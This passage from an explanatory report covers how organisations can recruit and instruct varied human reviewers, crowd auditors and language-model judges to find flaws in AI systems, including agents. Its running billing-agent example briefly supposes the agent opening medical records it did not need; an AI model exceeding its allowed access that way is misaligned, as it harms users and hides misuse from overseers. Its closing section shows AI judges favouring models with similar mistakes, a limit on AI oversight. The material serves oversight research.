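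Using style in this way has almost no downside. If style doesn't affect which flaws people find, the organiser has still chosen between equally good applicants. Lowering the minimum skill level to get a better mix is riskier, because it gives up a known amount of skill for a benefit that may not exist. If everyone above that level has a comprehensive style, the organiser can advertise more widely or ask some of them to review differently from how they normally would.

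## Instructing similar reviewers to look in different ways

Finding a skilled reviewer with a different style can take weeks, while giving existing reviewers new instructions takes little effort. An organiser could ask reviewers to judge an AI system as somebody else would experience it, have them all follow a fixed list of questions, or give each a different job while reading. Researchers have tested each of these methods, but some counted barriers that would put users off a product, while others counted mistakes in the material under review.

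### Working through a task as Abi

A team using GenderMag reviews its own software from the perspective of a persona named Abi, Pat or Tim. The team goes through a task one step at a time and predicts where that persona would get stuck. Hilderbrand, Perdriau and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software*, followed ten software teams that used this walkthrough.

The team picks a persona, such as Abi, and adapts it to the product's users. It can change Abi's age, job and pronouns, but not the five styles. It then chooses a task and lists the subgoals and actions it requires. For each subgoal, the team asks whether Abi would have thought of it. For each action, it asks whether Abi would know what to do and, after doing it, know that it was right. Someone writes down each answer (yes, no or maybe), the reason for it and the style behind the reason.

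Suppose a team has built a screen where club treasurers can check the billing agent's work, and a treasurer named Abi is using it to find out whether the January bills are correct.

| Question | Answer and reason | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Will Abi think of checking the refunds? | Yes, because Abi wants the full picture before approving anything | Information processing |
| Will Abi know to press "Advanced trace"? | No, because it could waste an evening | Attitude toward risk |
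| After pressing it, will Abi know that was right? | Maybe not, because the page shows only step numbers and Abi may feel at fault | Self-efficacy |

Recording the style helps the team choose a fix, such as a plainer label for a button that looks risky. But this team has found two barriers without checking whether the agent subtracted the refunds. A walkthrough finds places where people will struggle with a product, which are only one class of flaw in an AI system.

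For this class of flaw, the predictions seem fairly accurate. Hilderbrand and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which other evidence confirmed over 90% of the usability problems that researchers had found with GenderMag. How much the persona contributes is less clear. *Finding Gender-Inclusiveness Software Issues with GenderMag*, a 2016 field study by Burnett, Peters and colleagues, reports on four teams that evaluated 99 subgoals and actions in their own software. The teams found problems at 55 of them and used one of the persona's styles to explain 25. No teams did an ordinary walkthrough for comparison, so they might have found some of those 25 problems without Abi.

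The results also varied a lot between teams. One team found problems at 18% of the steps it evaluated, while the other three found them at 68% or more. The team at 18% had little interest in the method and held its session because a supervisor required it. It also looked at different tasks from the others, so motivation may not be the whole explanation.

Walkthroughs with large groups take many person-hours. One team in the 2020 study brought seven people to a two-hour session and got through 14 steps, or one person-hour per step. The extra people contributed more points of view, but the team decided to continue with three people.

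### Three teams examine their own AI products

Anderson and colleagues (2025) studied whether the walkthrough works for AI products. Team Game was designing explanations for an AI that plays an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. Team Weather had a system that predicts when cold will damage wine grapes, and Team Farm was designing one to recommend when to water them. All three teams chose Abi, and in eight sessions they found 83 problems of six types.

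| Problem for the user | Found | Fixed | Style cited most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't interpret the AI's output | 27 | 14 | Risk and information processing (10 times each) |
| Sees no reason to look at the output | 19 | 10 | Risk (10) |
| Doesn't know what to do next | 12 | 8 | Information processing (5) |
| Can't see how the output relates to the input | 9 | 7 | Risk |
| Needs more detail | 9 | 4 | Information processing (5) |
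| Can't tell what has changed | 7 | 4 | Self-efficacy (6) |

The teams cited risk aversion more often than any other style, and the risk they had in mind was usually wasted time, not privacy or safety. For example, Team Game expected Abi to be interested in a chart of the AI's reasoning but to decide that understanding it would take too long for an uncertain benefit, so the team added a legend.

Some of Team Farm's problems are closer to oversight. Its screen described a plot of vines as "OK", and the team thought someone with a comprehensive style would want evidence and go to study the sensor graphs. That person might then never reach the next plot, which was dry and needed water.

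The 83 problems are all predictions, since nobody watched users run into them. One or two researchers joined each problem-finding session and helped with the evaluation, so a team working alone might find fewer. No team had time to repeat the exercise as Tim, so the study provides no evidence about barriers for confident, risk-tolerant users.

### The question the walkthrough left out

In the first five sessions, the teams found 54 problems, but nobody considered that Abi might not believe the AI. The original questions assume that a difficulty comes from either the user or the interface. After the fifth session, Team Game pointed out that with an AI product, a difficulty can also come from the AI being wrong.

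The researchers first asked whether Abi would believe the AI's output after each action. Team Farm found this confusing, went back to the original questions, and again overlooked the possibility that Abi might doubt the AI. The researchers then moved the question to just before each action, so that the team had to say what Abi would do both if Abi believed the AI's last output and if Abi didn't.

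Team Game used this version to consider whether Abi would review the AI's earlier moves after a game. Abi would have no reason to if Abi believed the AI, but if Abi doubted it, finding out what had gone wrong would become a task in itself. Team Weather discovered that its product gave a doubting user nothing to do, and one member said, "The assumption is that you believe me."

Teams found 17 problems in the two sessions that used the new version, an average of 8.5, compared with 10.8 in the first five sessions. The comparison isn't fair, because the teams had already found many problems by then. Although they had known all along that their AI could make mistakes, they started noticing a different kind of problem only after someone added the missing question to the form.

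Even in the new version, reviewers consider what Abi would do about a doubt, not whether the doubt is justified. A grower who distrusts a frost forecast needs a way to check it, and Team Weather's discovery could lead to one. But the team could complete the walkthrough without noticing that the forecast was five degrees too high.

### Who benefited from the redesigned explanations

Researchers later tested only Team Game's repairs with users. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, recruited 69 people with no AI background and measured their styles with the GenderMag survey. Each person watched two AI agents play three games against each other. Thirty-four people saw the original explanations of one agent's moves, and 35 saw the redesigned ones, which gave exact chances of winning and listed the agent's top five options for the move it had just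 made.

The researchers scored how well people understood the agent by awarding points for correct remarks about it and taking points off for incorrect ones.

| Average understanding score | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 109.1 | 129.1 |
| People with three or more Abi-like styles | 112.8 | 141.1 |
| Women | 99.1 | 127.5 |

Scores also rose a little for men and for people with mostly Tim-like styles, but not significantly. The gap between men's and women's median scores shrank from 44 points to 24.

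The researchers report all three differences in the table as significant, but they tested only for improvement because earlier studies had all found GenderMag helpful. Testing for harm as well would double the p-values, and only the result for women would stay below the usual 0.05 threshold.

Better understanding did not help people predict the agent's next move. Their predictions were slightly worse with the redesigned explanations, although this difference could be due to chance. In one case, the board had changed so much that the agent's next move was not among the five options listed for its previous move. Only 8 of the 35 people who saw the list predicted the move correctly, compared with 20 of the 34 who did not see it. A reviewer who relies on an agent's list of options may likewise overlook options that are missing from it.

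The study also provides a little evidence about finding flaws, because the researchers asked participants after each move whether the agent's reasoning was flawed. They scored three kinds of correct answer, such as noticing that the agent had missed a chance to win. The redesign did not significantly change how many people gave each kind. It did help people notice that the agent ignored its opponent's moves. The researchers counted this as a description of the agent's behaviour, but a reviewer might well report it as a flaw. The redesign worked as an explanation, but an organisation that wants reviewers to find more flaws should measure how many they find.

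### A fixed list of questions

Khanna and colleagues did count flaws in their 2022 experiment. They tested a procedure called After-Action Review for AI, which Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, had adapted from a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s. The army uses it for group discussions after training exercises, while the AI version guides one person through an agent's decisions. It has seven steps:

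1. A facilitator explains the rules of the evaluation and the situation the agent is in.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. Before a decision, the reviewer states what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the decision and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer explains why it happened, with the help of the agent's own explanation.
6. The reviewer says what they would change. Steps 3 to 6 are then repeated for the next decision.
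7. At the end, the reviewer sums up what they have learned from all the decisions.

The 65 participants had experience with strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent lose a simplified version of StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The agent chose its moves by predicting how the game would develop, and participants could inspect part of its tree of predictions. Ten of these predictions were flawed. In one, a damaged base recovered its health, which the rules do not allow. In another, the agent predicted a win after its own base had been destroyed.

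A coin toss decided who used the procedure. Both groups had a tutorial, saw the same explanations and predicted the agent's moves. For each decision and each problem they reported, the 33 people using the procedure also had to say why the agent acted as it did and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and they could create their own labels for problems. The other 32 described what they saw and moved around the tree as they liked. For each flaw, people earned one point for marking the right place and up to one more for describing it correctly.

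| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

People using the procedure did better on each of the ten flaws, and nobody without it found the sixth. The sixth was a prediction with one fewer soldier than two neighbouring predictions, even though the same moves could affect that number in all three. Spotting it meant comparing the three side by side. It was also the only flaw the researchers had not exaggerated to make it easier to see. Some people may still be able to find it without the procedure. If one in twenty could, there would be a 19% chance that none of 32 people did.

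If we treat recall as the chance of finding a flaw, three people without the procedure would together find at most 22% of the flaws, slightly less than one person found with it. An organiser could therefore gain more by changing the instructions than by tripling the number of reviewers.

The procedure has drawbacks, though. Khanna and colleagues found that people using it spent significantly longer on both decisions they reviewed, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. They also gave others more reports to check, as each person submitted about 11 beyond the two or so flaws they found, compared with between five and six for people without the procedure. Some of these were repeat reports of the same flaw, which also lowered the precision score.

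It isn't clear which part of the procedure produced the benefit. People whose labels referred to the game, to the AI's reasoning or to errors in counting tended to find more flaws, but better reviewers may write better labels. An organiser who wants the same benefit should copy the whole procedure before trying to shorten it.

Khanna and colleagues recorded people's age, gender, answers, clicks and sense of workload, but not their cognitive styles, so we don't know whether the procedure helps comprehensive or selective reviewers more. The rule about finishing a row would stop someone like Ingrid from jumping to whatever looked odd, so it may make selective reviewers work more like comprehensive ones. That could raise everyone's recall while making their remaining misses more alike.

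The procedure raised recall by about 15 percentage points and mixing styles by about 13, but the procedure's relative gain was much larger. Recall nearly tripled with the procedure, while the most mixed teams of five in the 2015 inspection study found 30% more flaws than the most similar ones. Neither comparison shows which approach would work better on the same task, because the 15 points are an average for individuals judging a game-playing agent and the 13 are for teams reading a requirements document. The evidence for the procedure is stronger because people were randomly assigned to use it, whereas the mixed teams may have contained better inspectors.

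### Giving each reviewer a different role

Perspective-based reading, a technique for inspecting requirements, gives each reviewer different instructions, whereas After-Action Review gives everyone the same ones. One reviewer reads as a tester and has to write a set of tests from the document, one reads as a designer and has to outline a design, and one reads as a user and has to write a manual. In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tested the technique in 1996 on professional developers at NASA.

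The tester writes at least one test for every requirement and answers five questions along the way:

1. Is there enough information to write a sensible test?
2. Would a similar test for another requirement give a contradictory result?
3. Will the test give the correct value in the correct units?
4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given what is known about the application?

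Suppose Petra, who has a comprehensive style like Karim's, reviews the billing agent's work as a tester. The brief mentions refunds, so she has to test them, and a £40 charge with a £40 refund exposes the flaw. If she also tests cancellations on the first and last days of a month, she will find Ingrid's bug too. A role that requires tests also makes people less likely to check without producing useful evidence, as many did in the coding experiment.

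At NASA, each developer first reviewed documents in their usual way and then, after training, reviewed other documents in one of the three roles. Basili and colleagues simulated teams by combining the findings of people in different roles. These teams found significantly more of the seeded flaws than teams using the usual technique. Since everyone used the usual technique first, practice may account for part of the improvement.

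A bigger difficulty in interpreting this result is that reviewers in the new teams had more detailed instructions and something to produce, as well as different roles. Each of them may therefore have found more flaws rather than different ones. Researchers need to compare the roles with each other to tell which happened.

Regnell, Runeson and Thelin made that comparison in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000). They assigned 30 students to the three roles, ten to each, and used two of the documents from the NASA experiment, about a cash machine and a parking garage. Students in different roles did not differ significantly in the share of flaws they found, how many they found per hour, or which ones they found. Their simulation suggested that 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences. A 1997 experiment by Ciolkowski and colleagues, with 51 participants, had also found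 no significant difference between roles across five classes of flaw.

If the role makes no difference to a reviewer's chance of finding any particular flaw, a tester, a designer and a user will together find no more flaws than three testers would. The organiser could then give everyone whichever role is easiest to teach. Regnell and colleagues do not rule out that other roles, or better instructions for these, would lead people to different flaws.

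The NASA results include one hint that roles do matter. According to Regnell and colleagues' summary, individuals using the roles on NASA's own documents did not find significantly more flaws than before, but the simulated teams did. This could be because people in different roles overlapped less in the flaws they found, or because each person improved by too little to detect in so small a sample.

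### Telling reviewers which flaws to look for

A more direct method is to assign each reviewer certain kinds of flaw to look for. In defect-based reading, one person might look for inconsistent data types, another for safety problems, and a third for ambiguous or missing information. In a 1995 experiment by Porter and colleagues, people reading this way found about 35% more flaws than people using a checklist or no set method. They found more of the flaws their instructions covered and no fewer of the others.

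Porter and Votta got the same results from 18 professional developers in 1998. But according to Regnell and colleagues, experiments in Bari in 1997 and Linköping in 1998 found no significant advantage, and one in Strathclyde in 1998 found an advantage on only one of two documents. A later analysis of all five studies suggested possible reasons for the difference. People in the two successful experiments knew the notation better and were in the United States, where cruise control, which one document described, was more common than in Europe. Instructions about what to look for may therefore work only if reviewers already understand the material.

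More detailed instructions aren't necessarily better. In a 1997 experiment with 48 students, Sørumgård compared perspective-based reading with a version that explained the roles more fully. Students with the fuller instructions took longer and reported fewer possible flaws, and their detection rate was no higher. Reviewers' experience may also matter. Shull's 1998 experiment with 66 students found that perspective-based reading helped those with little or moderate experience but didn't significantly help those with a lot. The technique also lowered the number of flaws found per hour.

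None of these experiments asked people to adopt another cognitive style while looking for flaws. An organiser could tell Petra to stop at the first odd step in the log and investigate it, as Ingrid would, but we don't know whether she would then find what Ingrid finds. The same is true of an AI model told to review as Abi or Tim. Petra might follow a lead less well than someone who does it by habit, or she might do it just as well and still read more of the log afterwards.

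An organisation can test this with its existing reviewers. It would pair reviewers of similar style and skill at random. In half the pairs, both people would get the same instructions, and in the other half, one would read the whole log first while the other followed the first lead. Everyone would have the same amount of time and the same seeded flaws to find. The different instructions would be worth using only if those pairs found more distinct flaws, on average, than pairs in which both people got the best single set of instructions.

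## Recruiting ordinary users to audit an AI system

New instructions can change how Petra reads the billing agent's log, but they can't give her a club member's knowledge of their own account. A member who returned a £40 jacket and is still billed for it knows at once that the bill is wrong. Organisations can use this kind of knowledge by running a crowd audit, in which many ordinary users search for harmful behaviour by an AI system.

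Imagining users is easier than recruiting them, but it has limits. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had all involved users in auditing. One, who worked on a recommendation system, had first tried personas, but the team found that these contained only what it already imagined. The practitioner also doubted that white colleagues could understand Black artists' perspectives "through fictional cards".

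### From one odd picture to a public apology

Some crowd audits begin without an organiser. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,984 tweets from four such audits, all about systems from 2019 and 2020. The largest concerned how Twitter cropped pictures for previews.

In September 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague. The preview always seemed to show Madland, even after he swapped the two faces. Other users then ran their own tests. Many put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a tall picture, with enough blank space between them that the software had to crop one out. It appeared to keep McConnell whichever man was on top. Because so many people used the same arrangement, they could compare their results.

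They disagreed about the explanation. Some blamed skin colour, while others suggested contrast, a smile or a pair of glasses. One user proposed darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's, which would help separate skin tone from the men's other features.

The number of tweets peaked three days after Madland's post. Twitter apologised and explained that the software selected the part of a picture most likely to draw the eye. Twitter dropped automatic cropping in May 2021, and its researchers measured how unequally the software had treated different racial and gender groups.

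Madland noticed a failure, and the crowd then looked for its cause. Users can be right about a failure without establishing its cause, as the audit of the Apple Card suggests. In November 2019, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others described similar gaps and blamed a sexist algorithm. New York's financial regulator investigated, found no illegal discrimination and attributed the trouble to a badly managed launch. At least one journalist thought the regulator's audit was inadequate. An organiser scoring such reports for precision would have to decide whether "our limits are different" and "the algorithm is sexist" are one claim or two.

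### What thousands of participants did

The other two audits concerned ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that labelled people's photographs to expose bias in a set of training images. Portrait AI was an app that repainted photographs in the style of old European portraits and often made people of colour look white. Li and colleagues sorted the tweets in all four cases by how each one contributed to the audit.

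| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes an explanation or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Supplies evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spreads the news | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Adds social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacts with anger or humour | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

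By these percentages, about 640 tweets in the cropping case proposed an explanation or a test, compared with fewer than 20 in the other three cases combined. The small figures are rough because the researchers coded 1,800 tweets by hand and used a classifier that was right 88% of the time for the rest. Many of the Portrait AI tweets labeled "evidence" were simply people sharing their portraits.

The cropping case involved 10,160 people, but about 94% of them posted once, usually to react to a failure that somebody else had found, so the total overstates how many people reviewed the system. Nobody divided the system into parts or checked that someone had looked at each one. Conversations were also scattered, so people could unknowingly repeat each other's tests. When Twitter later published the cropping code and held a competition to find other biases, participants found several more.

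The crowd's size did help to get a response. Portrait AI attracted only 1,440 tweets over 20 months, with no celebrity involvement and little press coverage. Its developer apologized in the app's description and promised to fix the problem "soon", but had not done so when Li and colleagues wrote. A company that runs its own audit doesn't need public anger to learn about a flaw, so it can invite fewer people and ask more of each.

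Li and colleagues looked for expertise only among the most active and most widely shared accounts, counting someone as an expert if their Twitter profile showed a relevant research or technical background. Seven of the ten people who tweeted most about cropping were experts, but only one of the ten who tweeted most about Portrait AI was. The cropping audit also had far more explanations and tests. Four cases are too few to show that the experts were the reason, especially since cropping was easy to test.

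### How experience guides a search

Tweets rarely show why people thought of looking where they did. To study this, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, had 23 people think aloud while searching Google Images. The participants began with five topics whose results the researchers already considered biased, such as "librarian", which produced mostly images of white women. Then they made up their own searches.

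For the next two weeks, 22 of them kept a diary of potentially harmful behaviour in any system they used. They sent in 160 reports, 86 from deliberate searches and 74 from behaviour they happened to notice. Someone who tests a system for an hour in an office would be unlikely to find problems by chance.

Participants often explained their ideas by referring to their own lives. One self-described plus-size participant noticed that pictures of groups left out larger people. The same person searched for "gamer" after talking to a partner who played video games, and another searched for "maid" because of the film *The Help*. Eleven participants drew on their own identity, eleven on people they knew, and twelve on news or other media. A person's demographic group therefore only partly predicts what they will think of checking.

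Experience also affected what people accepted. One participant thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while many others saw too little variety. Seven participants believed that search results should reflect reality, assumed that these did, and used them to learn what reality was like. A reviewer who does this will find nothing wrong with the results, because they are also the standard for judging them. After seeing mostly women in one set of results, a participant concluded, "I guess it's a predominantly women's field."

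The display also mattered, because Google Images shows many results at once. One participant noticed that the weddings were nearly all Western only after spotting one that wasn't. The pattern would have been harder to see if the pictures had appeared one at a time. A company auditing an agent could likewise show users twenty of the agent's decisions side by side.

Of the 160 reports, 84 gave some sign that an algorithm was involved, 126 explained why the behaviour was harmful, and 77 did both. Fewer than half did both partly because DeVos and colleagues had encouraged people to report things they were unsure about. Small groups later examined some of the reports and asked sensible questions about them. One group, discussing a claim that YouTube recommended game-design videos aimed at men, asked about the user's search history and whether personalised advertising was on.

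### Which differences between users matter

A user can contribute knowledge of what an output means in their life, skill at testing it, or an unusual way of looking at it. One person can have all three, but an organiser would recruit for each differently.

| Difference | How it could help | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Lived experience | Suggests where to look and what should have happened | DeVos and colleagues, from what participants said and wrote |
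| Demographic group | Makes some experiences more likely | DeVos and colleagues, by questionnaire |
| Expertise | Helps to design a test that separates two explanations | Li and colleagues, for top contributors only |
| Cognitive style | Affects how much a person reads and when they stop | Neither |

DeVos and colleagues also asked about "tech savviness" and familiarity with algorithms. Both are closer to computer self-efficacy than age or religion is, but neither measures it, and the questionnaire included no questions about information processing. An organiser therefore can't learn from their study whether to mix comprehensive and selective users.

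Even the evidence for lived experience is indirect. Participants said their experience gave them ideas, which is good evidence about how they searched. But DeVos and colleagues did not compare the detection rates of people with and without a given experience, or of a varied group and an equally large group of similar people. A small test would be possible because all 23 participants searched for the same five starting subjects. A table of which participants found which known biases would show whether people with different experiences missed different ones.

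In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) gave 17 people without technical backgrounds a tool called IndieLabel to help them look for problems in Perspective API, which scores how toxic online comments are. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, these users found the problems that technical experts had already identified and others that nobody had flagged before. The less familiar problems included the system's failure to catch veiled hate and its penalising of slurs that had been reclaimed by the groups they once targeted.

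The users' backgrounds may not explain everything they added, because they also had a new tool and started after the experts had finished. Experience would plausibly help someone recognise a reclaimed slur, but giving the same tool to a fresh group of experts would help separate the effect of background from these other factors.

### Judging harm and finding errors

Much of the evidence that people's backgrounds matter comes from safety ratings, in which people judge whether an AI system's output is harmful. Aroyo and colleagues released the DICES datasets in 2023 to preserve the disagreements that a single majority label would hide. In one dataset, 123 raters of various genders and ethnicities all judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. In the other, 173 raters from the United States and India shared 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 judging each. In 2025, Rastogi and colleagues did something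 similar for AI-generated images with DIVE, a dataset covering 1,000 prompts. They found that demographic groups differed significantly in how harmful they thought the images were, and that the differences depended on the content.

These are differences in judgement. The researchers showed raters each item, whereas an auditor must first come across the output. Suppose the billing agent sends 200 payment reminders, and one threatens to put a member's name on the clubhouse noticeboard. Some people would call this humiliating, and others would consider it normal for a club. Two groups of auditors might report it equally often for different reasons.

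| | Read that reminder | Would judge it harmful | Report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Group B | 60% | 30% | 18% |

A rating study would measure only the middle column, so Group A would look three times as useful as Group B, but the two groups do equally well in an audit. Group A needs more time or a better way to search, and Group B needs someone else to judge what it finds. If Group B did the reading and Group A judged what Group B had read, the chance of a report would rise to 54%.

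Anybody who approves a bill that leaves out the refund has made a mistake, whatever their background, whereas two people may both read the reminder carefully, discuss it, and still disagree about the noticeboard. Large differences in safety ratings are therefore a good reason to have varied people judge harm, but they don't show that a varied group will find more errors in arithmetic or code.

Both kinds of difference can affect the same audit. The person who searched for "gamer" had an idea about where to look, which affects detection. The person who thought the results for "beautiful woman" were fine had seen the same kind of pictures as everyone else but judged them differently. An organiser could tell these cases apart by recording what each auditor looked at as well as what they reported.

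### Whom to invite

All 12 practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed thought it was important to find users with relevant backgrounds, and all had trouble recruiting them. Six said it was hard even to decide which groups mattered most. One image search team considered combinations of characteristics until "the demographics just blew up into a billion different categories".

Recruiters may find it easier to start with what the system does and ask who could notice a mistake. For the billing agent, this could mean members who have had refunds, cancelled near the end of a month, paid for a whole family or fallen behind with their fees. A club can find people with these experiences in its own records. Demographic groups matter more when the possible harm depends on them, as with offensive labels or images.

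Inviting people at random is an inefficient way to reach a small group. If 5% of members have had a refund, a random group of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The organiser would need 59 people to be 95% sure of getting at least one. Inviting three members who have had refunds requires fewer people and is more reliable.

But small groups can be hard to reach. Six of the practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or existing relationships with users. One American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea to judge its labels for a sea whose name the two countries dispute. People recruited through staff will probably resemble the staff in ways that nobody has measured, including cognitive style.

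Advertising more widely brings in different people, but they still resemble one another. DeVos and colleagues advertised on social media, Craigslist and the mailing lists of community groups, and 65 people filled in their questionnaire. They invited every man who responded, yet only 30% of their participants were men, and no applicant was "very conservative". They suspect the topic appealed most to people affected by algorithmic bias. An advertisement about trying out a new AI agent might instead attract confident, risk-tolerant people, who were the keenest to use AI in the survey by Choudhuri and colleagues. An organiser could run both advertisements and stop accepting the kinds of people they already have enough of.

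Cognitive style can then decide between applicants who have equally relevant experience, just as it can between equally skilled reviewers.

How people are paid affects what they send in. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 per diary report for up to six reports, and participants averaged just over seven. Paying per report is simple but gives people a reason to submit weak ones. All 12 practitioners paid their auditors, and some found it hard to set a price for open-ended work. One team wanted to reward good feedback but gave up when it couldn't define "good". Paying for time avoids this problem but doesn't reward effort.

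### How much to direct them

Users who get no guidance may misunderstand the task or leave out details that developers need. Eight of the practitioners wanted better ways to guide users, but six worried that too much guidance would make users search where the company had already looked. One gave the example of asking whether an output is biased against Asians or women, which leads people to look for those particular biases.

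Deng and colleagues (2025) built WeAudit to guide users through audits of generative AI. Forty-five students used it and produced 164 reports, whose tags clustered around race and gender. The examples that WeAudit showed could have primed the students to look for similar things, but harms involving race and gender may also have been the most common or the easiest to see. The clustering alone therefore doesn't prove that the examples were responsible.

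The same thing may have happened in the interviews by DeVos and colleagues. After searching for "thug", one of the five subjects the researchers had chosen, participants tried "criminal" and "police". They also tried unrelated ideas such as "Chinese food". Without a group that saw no examples, we can't tell how many original ideas the examples displaced.

One solution is to let people search freely before showing them examples or a list of possible harms. The organiser keeps the two sets of reports separate to see what the guidance added. With enough users, half could start with examples and half without.

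*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent proposes things to try, another points out possible failures and a third drafts the report. This could help people who don't know where to begin. But if users receive similar suggestions, they may all test the same few things, which would reduce the benefit of recruiting people with different backgrounds.

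Some guidance carries little risk of this kind. An image-search practitioner wanted users to change one small word in a query and see whether the results changed, which suggests a way to test but leaves users free to choose the subject. When another practitioner's team explained the reasons for its design decisions, users began to ask whether they wanted recommendations made that way at all.

### When only one user objects

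All 12 practitioners found it hard to combine and interpret users' reports. In crowd work such as labelling pictures, a company might discard the answers of somebody who keeps disagreeing with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who recognises the harm. One practitioner imagined a sample that everyone accepted except "auditor number 39", who had noticed something the others hadn't.

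A single objection can also be mistaken, so someone has to check it. In the WeAudit study, people who verified others' reports could miss harms that users from minority groups had pointed out. If a user reports that a label is offensive in Korean, votes from three people who don't know Korean are very weak evidence against the report. However the organiser merges reports, one that depends on particular knowledge should go to someone who has that knowledge.

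Eight practitioners said that their companies would prioritise some users' concerns over others'. One expected the business team to listen to researchers from a major institute before a community college user who raised the same problem, and called this "yelling power". When developers asked another practitioner what percentage of users disliked their recommendations, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called distracting. An organiser can reduce favouritism towards certain users by hiding who sent each report until someone has assessed it, as long as the report still includes any of the sender's experience needed to understand it.

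Six practitioners also mentioned the risk of bad publicity. One had seen users search for the worst output they could get and post it on social media instead of reporting it. A company that fears this may invite only loyal customers, who could be less inclined to look for problems.

### What users cannot see

Users can audit only what they have access to. Anyone could test Twitter's cropping with two photographs, but testing the Apple Card for bias between spouses required a married couple both willing to apply for credit. Li and colleagues point out that the people most affected by software for allocating housing or predicting crime may have no way to test it and may not know it exists.

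Some failures don't show up in any one person's results. A club member can't tell from their own bill that the agent charges women more than men on average. Hansson could see a gap because he and his wife compared their credit limits. An organiser can let users compare results if they agree to share them, or give users invented accounts that differ in only one respect.

People are also more likely to complain about mistakes that cost them money. Members will probably report missing refunds and charges for cancelled bookings, but someone the agent fails to bill may not notice or may keep quiet. Members can't see the log, so they wouldn't know if the agent had opened medical records it didn't need or had passed a test only on the second attempt. Finding those flaws takes a reviewer with access to the log, such as Karim or Ingrid.

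## Adding AI models as reviewers

A large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can read the billing agent's log in seconds, so an organiser could add one or several to the pool for little money. Developers already use models, which they call judges, to score other models' answers. A model would be worth adding if it noticed the missing refunds that Ingrid overlooked. But the billing agent is also built on a language model, so a second model might misread the brief in the same way.

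### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* therefore introduced a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

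CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of multiple-choice questions on which the two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Expected agreement is the share on which two models with the same accuracies as these would agree if their right answers fell on random questions and their wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

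Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each gets 80 right.

| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1.3 | 9 |
| Total agreement | 65.3 | 81 |

CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. Both models are wrong on 12 questions and give the same wrong answer to nine. If they had given different wrong answers to all 12, CAPA would drop to 0.19. An older measure, error consistency, would be 0.50 in both cases because it ignores which wrong answer a model gives.

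The full version of CAPA also uses the models' confidence. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds the products. Two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions then count as about half agreeing, although their top answers differ.

Because a reviewer either finds a flaw or misses it, there is only one way to be wrong, so CAPA reduces to error consistency. If two AI reviewers each find 80 of 100 seeded flaws and both miss the same 12, their CAPA score is 0.50. Together they find 88 flaws, while two equally accurate reviewers whose misses were independent would find 96 on average.

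A positive CAPA score doesn't prove that two models think alike. The chance calculation assumes every question is equally hard, so hard questions alone can raise the score, just as they give two reviewers of the same style a positive covariance.

### Models judging similar models

*Great Models Think Alike* used CAPA to compare nine judges with 39 other models. Without an answer key, the judges marked the models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84.

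That correlation arises partly because better models deserve better marks and also resemble capable judges. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

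*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. A judge accepts a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the model it is marking. Judges in the study therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. They underrated more accurate models because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong. An AI reviewer weaker than the billing agent could therefore miss some flaws and report correct work as flawed.

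A different AI product may still make the same mistakes as the one it reviews. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### Whether the most capable models share the most mistakes

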